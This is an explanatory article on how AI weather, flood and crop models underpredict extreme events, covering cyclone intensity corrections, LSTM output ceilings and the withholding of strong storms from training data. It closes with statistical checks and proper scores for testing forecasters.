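Splitting the mean absolute error of raw AIFS by direction gives 0.05 knots of overprediction and nearly 29 of underprediction. In cases of rapid intensification, its mean absolute error and the size of its bias were both 71.1 knots, which means its errors were all in the same direction. For AIFS-TC worldwide, the mean absolute error was 10.8 knots, with about 4 knots from overprediction and 6 from underprediction.

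The correction works in five steps.

1. A tracking program finds the storm in the AIFS forecast and reads off its position, maximum wind and central pressure.
2. The system cuts out the forecast winds, temperature, humidity and pressure pattern around the storm at four heights, and adds the storm's observed position and strength at the start of the forecast.
3. It condenses all this into 112 numbers.
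4. Five sets of decision trees use all 112 numbers, and five neural networks use 33 of them together with the cut-out maps. Each predicts how far the AIFS wind will be from the true wind.
5. The system averages the trees and the networks separately, combines the two averages with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and adds the result to the AIFS wind.

Allen and colleagues trained five sets of trees and networks on storms from 2016 to 2024, holding back a different fifth of the storms for each set. Separate models correct central pressure. An AI coding agent, Claude Fable 5, designed the features, wrote the code and ran the evaluation in a few hours, following one scientist's instructions.

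AIFS-TC's training gave double weight to errors on cases of rapid intensification. Suppose a model minimizes squared error, and a storm has a 20% chance of reaching 110 knots and will otherwise stay at 60. Without the extra weight, the model would forecast the mean, 70 knots. Doubling the weight on the 110-knot outcome doubles its odds from 1:4 to 2:4, so the model treats its probability as one-third and forecasts about 77 knots. Its forecasts for such storms would be 7 knots too high on average. AIFS-TC's average bias is still slightly negative, so it shows no sign of overshooting overall.

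Raising every AIFS wind forecast in the two American basins by 35 knots would remove the average bias there, but forecast winds in cases of rapid intensification would still be about 36 knots too low. AIFS-TC's forecasts for these cases are 19.5 knots too low, so it has learned to make larger corrections for at least some of the storms that need them.

The differences between AIFS-TC, FNV3 and the official forecasts are mostly too small to be meaningful. In cases of rapid intensification, AIFS-TC had a mean absolute error of 20.9 knots (95% confidence interval 14.8 to 29.3), compared with 23.8 knots for FNV3 and 20.1 knots for the official forecasts. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026), ECMWF's own account, reports an error of about 23 knots for AIFS-TC. The comparison slightly favours the AI systems, because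 both need data that arrive after the official forecast is due. Allen and colleagues retrained AIFS-TC with a 12-hour delay and found no significant change.

### Why every forecast of rapid intensification is too low

The official forecasts had almost no bias across all cases in the two basins (+0.6 knots) but averaged 19.7 knots too low when storms intensified rapidly. Nearly all the errors in those cases were underpredictions, as expected when cases are grouped by outcome.

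If a storm with winds of 70 knots has a 30% chance of gaining 40 knots in a day and a 70% chance of gaining 5, the forecast that minimizes the average squared error is 85.5 knots. That forecast is 24.5 knots too low if the storm intensifies rapidly (by at least 30 knots in a day) and 10.5 knots too high if it doesn't.

Cangialosi and colleagues report that rapid intensification accounted for about 10% of Atlantic forecasts in 2025. If the share was similar across both basins, official forecasts in the other 90% of cases must have been about 3 knots too high on average. For example, forecasters expected Hurricane Jerry to strengthen, but it did not. A sample of rapidly intensifying storms would leave out the large errors that resulted.

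The center's evaluation partly avoids this by scoring cases in which rapid intensification either occurred or was forecast, so false alarms count too. In those cases from 2023 to 2025, the official Atlantic forecasts had lower errors than the models at nearly every lead time. In the eastern Pacific, the official forecasts were among the best up to 36 hours, but some models did better beyond that.

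Selection alone can't explain the raw AIFS bias of -71.1 knots. AIFS-TC removed about 52 of those knots using little more than the AIFS forecast and the storm's starting position and strength, so at least that much came from a defect. The remaining 20 or so are harder to explain. A correction, a purpose-built AI model and a team of human forecasters all came within 4 knots of each other, as would be expected if they were near the limit of what anyone can foresee with today's information. AIFS-TC doesn't use satellite images or measurements of ocean heat, and adding them might help, but the human forecasters had satellite images and were no less biased.

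There is also some evidence of bias that selection alone doesn't explain. Across all storms in the eastern Pacific, official five-day wind forecasts averaged 5.6 knots too low from 2020 to 2024 and 5.7 knots too low in 2025. In the Atlantic, they averaged 8.8 knots too low in 2025 but only 1.6 knots too low over the previous five years. The 2025 Atlantic season had three Category 5 hurricanes, the second-highest total on record, so its average partly reflects an unusual set of storms.

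Global models still detect very few cases of rapid intensification. Hu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving sources of uncertainty in AI weather forecasting*, tested Pangu-Bayes, a 48-member AI ensemble, on 90 cyclones from 2023. Its critical success index for rapid intensification was 0.080, compared with an average of 0.009 for the competing systems. Hu and colleagues attribute the improvement in wind forecasts to a separate module that estimates storm intensity, because the winds on the forecast maps were much less accurate.

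### Hurricane Melissa

Melissa became a tropical storm over the Caribbean on 21 October 2025. *Reflecting on the 2025 Atlantic Hurricane Season* reports that the storm's winds rose from 75 to 140 miles per hour in the 24 hours from the evening of 25 October, a gain of about 56 knots and nearly twice the threshold for rapid intensification. The Eyewall's *2025 Atlantic Hurricane Season in review* reports that Melissa's winds peaked at 190 miles per hour, tying the Atlantic record, and were 185 miles per hour at landfall in Jamaica.

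The forecasters did much better than they had with Otis two years earlier. Slides from NOAA, the center's parent agency, show that five days before landfall the center predicted rapid strengthening to Category 4. Four days before, it forecast a major hurricane over western Jamaica, with a position error of only 11 nautical miles. Category 4 ends at 156 miles per hour, so the five-day forecast was still about 30 miles per hour or more below the landfall wind. But people prepare for a Category 4 much as they do for a Category 5, whereas those in Otis's path had been told to expect a tropical storm. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) credits the company's model with helping the center by predicting both the rapid intensification and the landfall.

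ECMWF reports that some members of its physics-based ensemble predicted the rapid intensification in forecasts made between 23 and 25 October, but that the spread among members was large.

Allen and colleagues show one forecast of Melissa from each system. Raw AIFS never forecast more than tropical-storm winds (below 64 knots) for a storm that peaked at about 165 knots. AIFS-TC and FNV3 roughly followed its development, but their winds were too low at the peak. That isn't evidence against either of them, because Melissa was chosen for its outcome. The raw AIFS forecast does count against that model, because it gave similar winds for the other two strong storms in the comparison and would have done so however often such storms became hurricanes.

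### Finer grids, or forecasting the wind directly

DaYu-TC addresses the resolution problem by placing a regional model with a 0.1-degree grid inside a global one with a 0.25-degree grid. Hou and colleagues tested it on 16 typhoons from 2023 in the western North Pacific. Compared with the global model alone, the regional model cut the root-mean-square error in maximum wind by 22% to 33% at lead times from 12 hours to five days, and it improved wind forecasts for all 16 storms. Without retraining, it also cut the wind errors of three other global AI models by 23% to 29%.

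On the third day of the forecast for Koinu, the regional model reduced the shortfall in wind speed from about 42 knots to 7. By the fifth day, its winds were closer to the observed value than those in ECMWF's analysis, although Hou and colleagues had trained it on such analyses. The finer grid probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, because they also trained the regional model on different data from the global one and on more cyclones, with an objective that emphasized strong winds and low pressure. The remaining errors were still large, at about 32 knots three days ahead.

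Google DeepMind's cyclone model forecasts winds accurately despite its coarse grid. The openly released version, *WeatherNext Cyclones*, outputs a storm's maximum wind, central pressure and wind radii separately from the usual weather maps, so the grid doesn't have to resolve the strongest wind. The developers trained the model on nearly 20 terabytes of global weather data and records of almost 5,000 past storms, so it learned the winds from storm records instead of from ERA5. Chalumeau and colleagues found the winds too weak in FGN, which uses the same kind of network and a grid of the same size, but they took those winds from the weather maps.

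Google DeepMind published its results in *Nature* in August 2026. On storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts of track, strength and wind structure were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. A smaller version with grid squares of 111 km also performed well, which the company says surprised scientists and is still unexplained. This may be because most of the predictable part of a storm's strength depends on its current state and wider surroundings, both of which a coarse model can represent. The success of AIFS-TC, which also works from a coarse forecast, is consistent with this explanation.

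The company also increased the ensemble from 50 members in 2025 to 1,000 in 2026. If a storm has a 2% chance of intensifying explosively, a 50-member ensemble would miss that outcome about 36% of the time, even if every member were a fair draw from the possible futures. A 1,000-member ensemble would include about 20 members that show it.

Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that the DeepMind model's wind errors matched those of the official forecasts across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific in the 2026 season up to 6 September. The best wind forecasts came from HCCA, which combines several models according to their past performance and tries to correct their known biases. These averages cover every storm, and most storms don't intensify rapidly, so they are weak evidence about rapid intensification, for which FNV3's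 forecasts were still 23 knots too low in 2025.

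## Severe events beyond the range of the training data

AIFS-TC and Google DeepMind's cyclone model were trained on records that included many violent hurricanes, but some floods, storms and droughts are worse than anything in a model's training data. Certain types of model cannot forecast such an event because they cannot output values above a fixed maximum. Other types could forecast one in principle, but mostly don't.

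### Decision trees

A regression tree sorts past cases into groups, called leaves, using yes-or-no questions about the inputs. Its forecast for a new case is the average outcome in the leaf where that case lands. Suppose a tree is trained on nine past storms to forecast a river's flow from the day's rain. Flow is given in millimetres per day, the depth a day's flow would have if spread evenly over the catchment (the area that drains into the river).

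| Leaf | Rain (mm) | Past flows (mm per day) | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 20 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 20 to 60 | 6, 10, 14 | 10 |
| 3 | Over 60 | 20, 30, 70 | 40 |

Storms of 65 mm and 300 mm both land in the third leaf, so the tree forecasts 40 for both. A random forest averages many such trees, each trained on a different random draw of the cases. Its forecast is a weighted average of past flows, so it can never exceed 70, the largest of them, and it rarely gets close. Even if every tree trained on the largest flood gave it a separate leaf, roughly a third of the trees would not have been trained on it. If those trees forecast 30, the forest would forecast about 57 for an exact repeat of the record storm.

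Boosted-tree models, such as XGBoost, start from the average outcome and add trees in sequence. Each new tree predicts the remaining error, and the model adds a fraction of that prediction to its forecast. Because the forecast is a sum of leaf values instead of an average, it can exceed the largest past outcome. Suppose the flow was 10 after light rain on dry soil, 30 after heavy rain on dry soil and 30 after light rain on wet soil, and the record has no case of heavy rain on wet soil. Boosted trees that each split the data once would learn to add 20 for heavy rain and 20 for wet soil, and would forecast 50 for the two together. A random forest could not forecast more than 30. But once the rain exceeds the highest split point in any of the boosted trees, more rain does not change their forecast.

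The limit applies to whatever quantity the trees predict. The trees in AIFS-TC predict a correction to another model's wind forecast, so they limit the size of the correction and not the wind itself.

Linear regression puts no upper limit on its forecasts. If flow rose by half a millimetre for each millimetre of rain in the training data, the model forecasts 150 mm more flow for 300 mm more rain. That can still be too low, because a larger share of each extra millimetre runs off once the soil is saturated.

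### A flood model with a ceiling

The LSTM, the recurrent network behind many flood forecasts, has a ceiling that anyone can calculate from its weights. It stores its memory in a set of cells. At each step it squeezes every cell's value into the range from -1 to 1 and multiplies the result by a "gate" between 0 and 1. The last layer multiplies each of these numbers by a fixed weight and adds them up with a constant. No cell can contribute more than the size of its weight, so

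highest possible forecast = constant + sum of the sizes of all the weights

With a constant of 5 and three cells with weights of 30, -20 and 10, the highest possible forecast is 65. The forecast reaches 65 only if the cells equal 1, -1 and 1 at the same time. If heavy rain brings them only to 0.9, -0.5 and 0.8, the forecast is 50.

*Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks* (Baste, Klotz and colleagues, 2025) applied a formula for an LSTM's maximum output, which Kratzert and colleagues derived in 2024, to networks trained on 196 Swiss catchments. The maximum averaged 73 mm per day across five networks. The training data included 66 days above 73 mm, one of them a flood of 183 mm, so the networks could not reproduce floods that they had processed 20 times each in training.

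The researchers then tested the networks on artificial storms. For 201 days of heavy rain in 25 catchments, they replaced the recorded rain with the amount expected once in 50, 100 or 300 years. The highest forecast was 60 mm per day, and it did not increase even when they raised the rain to 1,000 mm a day for several days in a row. For comparison, Switzerland's wettest year on record had 4,173 mm in total. Larger networks and more varied data raised both limits, but both stayed below the largest floods in the training data.

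| Cells | Training data | Ceiling (mm per day) | Highest forecast reached | Largest flow in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | Switzerland | 73 | 60 | 183 |
| 256 | Switzerland | 120 | 75 | 183 |
| 256 | Switzerland and United States | 194 | 110 | 299 |

In the three catchments with the strongest response, rain rose by 39% between the 50-year and the 300-year storm, while the LSTM's peak flow rose by only 6%. The researchers supplied the rain, so unpredictable weather can't explain this. Baste and colleagues found that the gates controlling what enters and leaves the LSTM's memory were blocking new rain or discarding the record of earlier rain. The memory cells had not simply filled up, since about 40% to 75% of them were near their bounds in the one-day storms, and that share hardly changed as the rain increased. Three-day storms filled more of the cells, and the LSTM's shortfall against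 the comparison model was then smaller.

That comparison model was a hybrid, in which an LSTM sets the parameters of a conventional model that tracks water through the soil and conserves it. The hybrid's predictions have no ceiling, and its predicted peak flow rose by 51% in the same three catchments. But it was less accurate on average. The median catchment's skill score, measured against always forecasting the average flow, was 0.79 for the hybrid and 0.84 for the LSTM. The LSTM also had a smaller error on the 201 real storms before the researchers altered them, so someone choosing between the two on past performance would pick the LSTM despite its ceiling.

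The reason training produces such a low ceiling is less clear. Baste and colleagues list the rarity of large floods, the squared-error objective and noisy records as possible causes, but do not decide between them. Days above 73 mm made up about 0.01% of the training data. The rainfall records for some of those days may also have looked ordinary, in which case even an ideal conditional mean would have been well below the flow that followed. Neither the rarity of such days nor the noise in the records justifies forecasting 60 mm after 1,000 mm of rain.

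*HydroTuring* (2026), a set of tests that checks river models against physical laws, found similar behaviour in a publicly released LSTM from the same line as Nearing and colleagues' 2024 global flood model. The test enlarged a storm in steps up to ten times the largest one, adding up to 526 mm of rain. The soil in the test catchment could hold 320 mm, so at least 206 mm of the 526 mm should have run off, apart from any evaporation, but the LSTM's predicted flow rose by only 35 mm. Some inputs were unavailable for the artificial catchment, so the testers derived them from the weather or used training averages, which may have weakened the response somewhat.

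The same LSTM also had a lower limit on the river flow it could predict. During two years without rain, its predicted flow fell to a steady value learned from the training catchments and stayed there. A model like this would underpredict the severity of unprecedented river droughts as well as unprecedented floods.

### Cyclones removed from the training data

No simple formula gives the limit of a global AI weather model, so researchers have to find it by experiment. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed strong storms from the training data. "Gray swan" is their term for an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. They used FourCastNet, an early AI weather model that takes little compute to train, and measured a storm's strength by its central pressure. They prepared five versions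 of the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015 and trained five models on each, starting from different random weights.

| Training data | What the researchers removed | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | Strengthened fairly accurately, though somewhat too little |
| Random cut | A random quarter of the samples, but none with strong cyclones | About the same as with full data |
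| No strong cyclones | All samples with a pressure below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics, also a quarter of the total | Pressure barely fell below 980 |
| No strong Pacific cyclones | The same, but only for the western Pacific | Western Pacific storms strengthened, many to well below 970 |
| No strong Atlantic cyclones | The same, but only for the North Atlantic | Atlantic storms strengthened, many to well below 970 |

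A pressure of 988 hectopascals in ERA5 corresponds roughly to a Category 3 storm, so the third version of the data contained almost no storms above Category 2. The test storms were the 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hectopascals for at least 12 hours, which the researchers treated as Category 5. They started each forecast from 51 slightly different estimates of the weather and made 5,100 forecasts in total for each version of the data.

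One of the 20 was Hurricane Lee, whose winds rose by 85 miles per hour in 24 hours in 2023. Nearly all forecasts from the models trained on the full data brought Lee's pressure below 970 hectopascals, but about a day late. In every forecast from the models trained without strong cyclones, Lee weakened at first, then strengthened slowly, and its pressure stayed above 980 for all five days. When the researchers started forecasts after a storm had passed the 988 threshold, these models weakened it back towards the range in their training data.

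Limited predictability can't account for the difference, because the models with full data forecast the same storms from the same starting points. The amount of data can't either, since removing an equally large random portion did no harm. An output ceiling is also unlikely. Without the strong tropical cyclones, the training data still had many winter storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa, so the models had learned to output such values, but for a different kind of storm. Winter storms draw their energy from the contrast between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from heat released by condensing water, and the two have different relationships between pressure and wind.

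Ordinary evaluation would not have revealed the problem. The models trained without strong cyclones forecast global weather, cyclone tracks and Category 1 and 2 storms as well as the others did. Their forecasts of Lee look like plausible forecasts of a moderate hurricane.

Strong storms in one ocean helped the models forecast strong storms in another. Without any from the western Pacific in training, FourCastNet still forecast three of the 13 western Pacific storms about as well as it did with full data, and it forecast them all to strengthen. Its forecasts were generally worse than with full data, which Sun and colleagues attribute to the smaller number of strong storms left to learn from. That explanation is reasonable for the Pacific version, since western Pacific storms accounted for about half of the strong cyclones removed worldwide. It is weaker for the Atlantic version, which lost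 only about 9% of them, so some of what a model learns about strong storms may be specific to an ocean.

The experiment covers one model and one kind of event. Newer models learn in much the same way, and the researchers expect them to share the weakness but have not repeated the test on them.

### The Dubai rainfall of April 2024

On 16 April 2024 a storm flooded Dubai. Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier report in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates* that 144 mm of rain fell in 24 hours at Dubai Airport, as much as usually falls in a year and a half. In ERA5, the average over a 100 km square around the city reached 60 mm in 12 hours. The highest such average from 1979 to 2021, a period that covers the models' training years, was 33 mm.

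*Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast the storm well. Five days ahead, both predicted a peak above 50 mm at about the right time and place. Eight days ahead, GraphCast still predicted more than 40 mm. Their totals for the whole event were only about 10% and 15% too low. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the storm accurately, so the event was fairly predictable.

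The success is consistent with the cyclone experiment because the storm was a record only for Dubai. The training data contained many mid-latitude storms of the same type elsewhere in the northern hemisphere with as much rain or more, up to 126 mm in 12 hours. A network like GraphCast applies the same weights at every point on the globe, so training on a storm over Florida changes the weights that later produce the forecast for Dubai. Many AI weather models also scale each input by its global average and spread instead of local ones, so 60 mm of rain has the same scaled value in a desert as anywhere else.

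To test this explanation, the researchers trained GraphCast further on altered data, in which they capped the rain in similar storms outside the Dubai area at 30 mm. The new forecast for Dubai peaked at slightly above 30 mm. The forecast winds and pressure pattern stayed about as good as before, as did the model's global scores over 72 test dates. This shows that GraphCast's rainfall forecast for Dubai depended on storms in other places. It is weaker evidence that the model cannot extrapolate, because in the altered data storms of this kind never produced more than 30 mm, and a model capable of extrapolating would have learned the same false limit. The cyclone experiment is a cleaner test because it removed the strong storms altogether.

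A third model, FuXi, had equally few local examples. Its one-day forecast reached 44 mm, so it could exceed the old local record of 33 mm, but its five-day forecast peaked at about 25 mm. The low five-day forecast is therefore more likely due to smoothing from rollout than to the limits of the local training data. FuXi's developers had extended the rollout to as long as 13 days, compared with three for GraphCast.

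GraphCast can also underpredict events within the global range of its training data. For the five heaviest rainstorms of this type from 2020 to 2023, each with 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours, its five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 mm. Some of that shortfall comes from selecting storms by their outcome, but how much can't be determined from five cases.

### Local records and new states

The Dubai storm broke a local record but resembled other storms in the training data, whereas the models trained without strong storms had no examples similar to Category 5 cyclones. Whether an event is new therefore depends on the model's whole training set, not on local history. For a model trained on a single river or region, the two are the same, so every local record is new. Adding American catchments to the Swiss ones raised the LSTM's ceiling, which suggests that large floods elsewhere can stand in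 for missing local ones.

An event can also be new because of how ordinary values combine. Around Dubai, neither the southerly wind nor the humidity was a local record, but together they carried northwards an amount of moisture far outside the local range. Checking each variable separately would have missed this. Similar combinations had occurred elsewhere in the northern hemisphere.

In *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) review 73 studies and distinguish extremes within the range of the training data from record-breaking ones. In one study they cite, the AI model FuXi-S2S forecast cold spells in Eurasia three to four weeks ahead, further than physics-based systems, but did less well on a cold spell with an unusual weather pattern that had few counterparts in the training data. They conclude, partly based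 on one global test, that physics-based models still have the advantage for record-breaking events. This matters more as the climate warms, because a warming climate produces new records much more often than a stable one.

### Corn yields in the 2012 drought

A common way to improve forecasts of rare events is to give those events more weight in training. Sun and colleagues point out that this can't help with events missing from the data, and they suggest adding storms generated by physics-based models. The closest substitute is to give more weight to the most similar past events, but a study of the 2012 drought in the US Corn Belt shows that this may achieve little.

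Gupta, Ming and Mohler (2026), in *Evaluating and improving crop-yield forecasting methods during extreme drought*, trained models on county corn yields from 1980 to 2011 and tested them on 2012. The inputs were past yields and 16 weather variables for April to early November, so the models had the actual weather of the growing season and only had to predict its effect on yield. The drought cut the national yield by about 13%, and the dryness of the air was outside the range of earlier years. The table shows R², here the share of the between-county variation in 2012 yields that each model explained.

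| Model | R² in 2012 |
|---|---|
| Extreme Lasso (linear, with extra emphasis on large errors) | 0.045 |
| Random forest | 0.140 |
| Boosted trees | 0.220 |
| TrAdaBoost (gives less weight to past cases unlike the target) | 0.399 |
| Lasso (linear) | 0.411 |
| VITA (neural network pretrained on weather data) | 0.559 |
| Lasso trained on 80% of the 2012 counties and tested on the rest | 0.788 |

The last row is a benchmark rather than a forecast because it uses yields from the drought itself, and it is a generous benchmark because neighbouring counties share the same drought. Even so, the gap between 0.411 and 0.788 for the same linear method suggests that the inputs contained much more information about the 2012 yields than the models could extract from earlier years.

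The two tree models did much worse than the ordinary linear models. A tree puts a county with air drier than any in the training data in the same leaf as the driest counties of the past, so it cannot distinguish a record drought from one well beyond the record. This probably explains at least part of the gap, but the study didn't test it. The random forest's average error was +19 bushels per acre, which by the paper's definition means that its forecasts were lower than the actual yields on average. Trees trained on better years would be more likely to forecast too much in a drought, so the sign may be reversed.

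Gupta and colleagues then gave extra weight to 1983, 1988, 1993 and 2002, which they describe as years of heat and drought. They also tried using only the two weather inputs that had mattered most in 2007 to 2011, the dryness of the air and the amount of water it could draw from a crop.

| TrAdaBoost in 2012 | Without extra weight on extreme years | With extra weight |
|---|---|---|
| All weather variables | 0.399 | 0.372 |
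| Two selected variables | 0.478 | 0.490 |

Choosing the right variables helped far more than weighting, which lowered the score in one case and raised it slightly in the other. Both effects of weighting were small, and other settings also changed between runs, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the weights. For VITA, extra weight alone reduced R² from 0.559 to 0.540. Combining it with a focus on weeks that resembled the 2012 growing season gave 0.560, practically the same as using neither. That version also used 2012's air dryness as its reference, which a forecaster would not have until late in the season.

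The choice of years may be part of the problem. Corn yields fell in 1993 mainly because of the Midwestern floods, so giving that year extra weight would train a model on the effects of waterlogged fields.

Weighting did work when the researchers applied it to cases from the drought itself. They added between 5 and 30 counties from 2012 to the Lasso model's training data and got the best results with 20 counties and heavy weights. Choosing counties at random worked better than spreading them evenly from the least dry to the driest. The method needs final yields from those 20 counties, which are not available until the harvest.

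## How to test whether a forecaster underpredicts

A long record of forecasts and outcomes can often show whether a forecaster is defective, but one missed disaster can't. The table lists six checks in a sensible order. The first five need only forecasts and outcomes, and the last needs forecast probabilities.

| Check | Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare the error with persistence and climatology (the long-term average for the season) | No better than the stronger of the two | The model has no useful signal, because none exists or because it missed it |
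| 2. Compare the spread of the forecasts with their correlation with the outcomes | Spread ratio clearly below the correlation | The model compresses its forecasts too much |
| | Spread ratio close to the correlation | Limited predictability explains the compression |
| 3. Average the errors by forecast and by outcome | Severe forecasts followed by even worse outcomes | A defect that a correction can reduce |
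| | Shortfall only when grouped by outcome | Limited predictability |
| 4. Count hits and false alarms in each severity class | Far fewer severe forecasts than an ideal forecaster would issue | Too much compression, an output limit or too few severe examples in training |
| 5. Score onsets separately | Misses while the event is already developing | The model ignores information that it has |
| | Misses only before the weather has turned | Uncertain timing |
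| 6. Test the probabilities | Severe events happen more often than forecast | Tail probabilities are too low |
| | Probabilities correct, single-number forecast mild | No defect, but the single number hides the risk |

### A fair test and two baselines

Developers should fix the test years, thresholds and severity classes before they see any results. Ahnaf and Sarkar split their Bangladesh data by the month being forecast, and their code checked that every training month came before every test month. But they disclose that they used scores from the test years to choose how many past months of data the SPEI-6 neural networks would read. The review *Geospatial foundation models and deep learning for climate resilience* (2026) warns about inputs that would not have existed on the day of the forecast, since reanalyses and monitoring products appear with a delay.

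A hypothetical drought model forecasts an index with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The outcomes correlate at 0.7 with the index's value on the day of the forecast. The model's forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.6 and correlate with the outcomes at 0.8. By the earlier formulas, its mean squared error is 0.40, compared with 0.60 for persistence and 1.00 for climatology. Its skill is 0.33 against persistence and 0.60 against climatology, so its forecasts contain a real signal.

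Either baseline can make a model look better than it is, persistence at long lead times and climatology when the quantity changes slowly. One month ahead, the best SPEI-12 model in Bangladesh had a skill of 0.872 against always forecasting the average. Persistence scored 0.850 on the same measure, so the model's skill against persistence was only about 0.15. Ahnaf and Sarkar cite a review that found that 20% to 25% of deep-learning drought studies report no explicit baseline.

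A climatology built from past observations gives zero probability to anything beyond the historical maximum. Van Velthoven and colleagues therefore reject it as a baseline for record-breaking weather and measure skill against a physics-based ensemble instead.

### Spread, slope and the two biases

An ideal conditional mean has a spread ratio equal to its correlation, r, and its forecasts plotted against the outcomes have a slope of r². The invented model has a lower spread ratio and a lower slope than an ideal forecaster with the same correlation. The last two rows assume bell curves.

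| | Invented model | Ideal forecaster with the same correlation | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Slope against outcomes | 0.48 | 0.64 | |
| Average forecast when the index is -2 | -0.96 | -1.28 | -2 |
| Average index when the forecast is -1 | -1.33 | -1 | |
| Months at -1 or below, per 1,000 | 48 | 106 | 159 |
| Months at -2 or below, per 1,000 | 0.4 | 6 | 23 |

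When the index is -2, the model's forecasts fall short by 1.04 on average. The ideal forecaster falls short by 0.72, so only the remaining 0.32 comes from a defect in the model. Multiplying every forecast by 4/3 would remove the defect, but it would reduce the mean squared error only from 0.40 to 0.36.

A tester can check the bias given the forecast without assuming normal distributions. The tester sorts the forecasts from mildest to most severe, divides them into groups, and compares the average forecast with the average outcome in each group. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) turns this comparison into a graph for forecasts of averages and other single numbers, with bands that show how far an unbiased forecast would deviate by chance.

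The table by outcome is still useful because it describes what people experience in a bad drought. The right baseline for its entries is the ideal forecaster's shortfall, not zero. Repeating both tables for each lead time, season and region also helps, because one overall correlation mixes easy cases with hard ones.

None of this shows whether the correlation could be higher. To check this, a tester can plot the errors against information available on the day of the forecast, such as soil moisture or recent rain. The errors of an ideal conditional mean are uncorrelated with any of this information. If the model's forecasts tend to be too mild when the soil is already drying quickly, the model isn't using all the available information.

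### Hits and false alarms in each severity class

The mildest qualifying events dominate pooled scores, so each severity threshold needs its own tally of events, hits and false alarms. The classes are best defined cumulatively, as "D3 or worse" instead of "D3", because otherwise a forecast of D4 before a D3 drought counts as a miss.

The invented model forecasts index values of -1 or lower 0.30 times as often as they occur, compared with 0.67 for the ideal forecaster. For values of -2 or lower, the ratios are 0.02 and 0.27. The model's defect is the gap between its ratio and the ideal one. A tester can get ideal hit and false alarm counts for comparison by simulating many pairs of forecasts and outcomes with the measured correlation and the correct spread. Rainfall and river flow don't follow bell curves, so simulating them requires a more suitable distribution.

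Another test is to make every forecast gradually more severe and count the hits and false alarms at each step. Van Velthoven and colleagues did this for temperature and wind, shifting each forecast by up to 1.5 standard deviations of the usual local variation in either direction. If a small shift toward severity adds many hits and few false alarms, the model ranks cases well but its forecasts are too mild. If false alarms rise as quickly as they would with random forecasts, the model has little information about severe events, and changing the threshold will not help.

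Counts can also reveal an output limit if the forecasts stop rising while the outcomes keep getting worse. To check, the tester can feed the model increasingly extreme inputs, as Baste and colleagues did with artificial storms for Swiss rivers. If the forecasts stay flat, the limit is probably in the model.

### Onset periods and steady periods

A model can score well overall by tracking droughts that are already established. Li and colleagues report that their LSTM for California had an average error of 0.33 drought categories over 12 weeks and a macro F1 of 0.9 for severe drought, but they found that it would do worse where drought scores rose rapidly.

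Scoring onsets separately requires a rule for when an onset begins and ends. Zhao and colleagues end the onset phase of a flash drought when soil moisture starts to rise or its average decline slows to less than 5 percentile points a week. They count the drought as lasting until soil moisture rises back above the 20th percentile. With such a rule, a tester can sort the record into onsets, continuing droughts and periods without drought, and calculate the error and the skill against persistence for each.

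Sorting weeks this way selects them by outcome, so even an ideal forecaster would look too mild in the onset weeks. A fairer test groups forecasts by their starting conditions. The first group contains every forecast issued while the soil was still moist, whether or not a drought followed, and the test counts onset hits, misses and false alarms. The second group contains every forecast issued during a week of rapid drying. Misses in the second group are stronger evidence of a defect because the model's inputs already showed the drying.

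If the model gives probabilities, the onset test doesn't require converting them to yes-or-no forecasts. Suppose droughts follow 50 of 1,000 forecasts issued over moist soil. A model whose onset probabilities average 5%, and are higher before the real onsets, may be making full use of its information even if it never gives an onset a probability above 50%.

### Scores for probabilities

A proper score is one whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. The simplest is the Brier score, which applies to events that either happen or don't:

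Brier score = average of (p - o)²

The Brier score for a forecast is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If a flood truly has a 10% chance, the expected score is 0.09 for a forecast of 10%, 0.10 for a forecast of 0% and 0.13 for a forecast of 30%. A forecaster therefore can't improve its expected score by overstating or understating the probability.

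The Brier score ignores how severe the event was. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) covers the whole range of outcomes:

CRPS = ∫ [F(z) - H(z)]² dz

F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be z or lower, and H(z) is 0 when z is below the actual outcome and 1 otherwise. The squared difference between F(z) and H(z) is the Brier score for that probability, so the CRPS integrates the Brier score over all thresholds z. It has the same units as the outcome, and for a forecast of a single number it equals the absolute error.

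The threshold-weighted CRPS uses the same formula but adds up only the part above a chosen threshold u:

threshold-weighted CRPS = ∫ from u upwards of [F(z) - H(z)]² dz

The score evaluates only the tail of each forecast but averages over every case, including those where nothing extreme happened. For droughts and cold, the integral runs over the values below the threshold. The score stays proper because the tester picks the threshold before seeing the outcomes.

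### A forecast of 41 °C against a record of 40 °C

Van Velthoven and colleagues illustrate the score with a place whose temperature record is 40 °C. The forecast is a normal distribution with a mean of 41 °C and a standard deviation of 1 °C, so the forecast chance of breaking the record is 84%. The scores below are calculated from the formulas.

| Outcome | Brier score for breaking the record | CRPS (°C) | Threshold-weighted CRPS (°C) |
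|---|---|---|---|
| 43 °C | 0.03 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| 38 °C | 0.71 | 2.44 | 0.60 |

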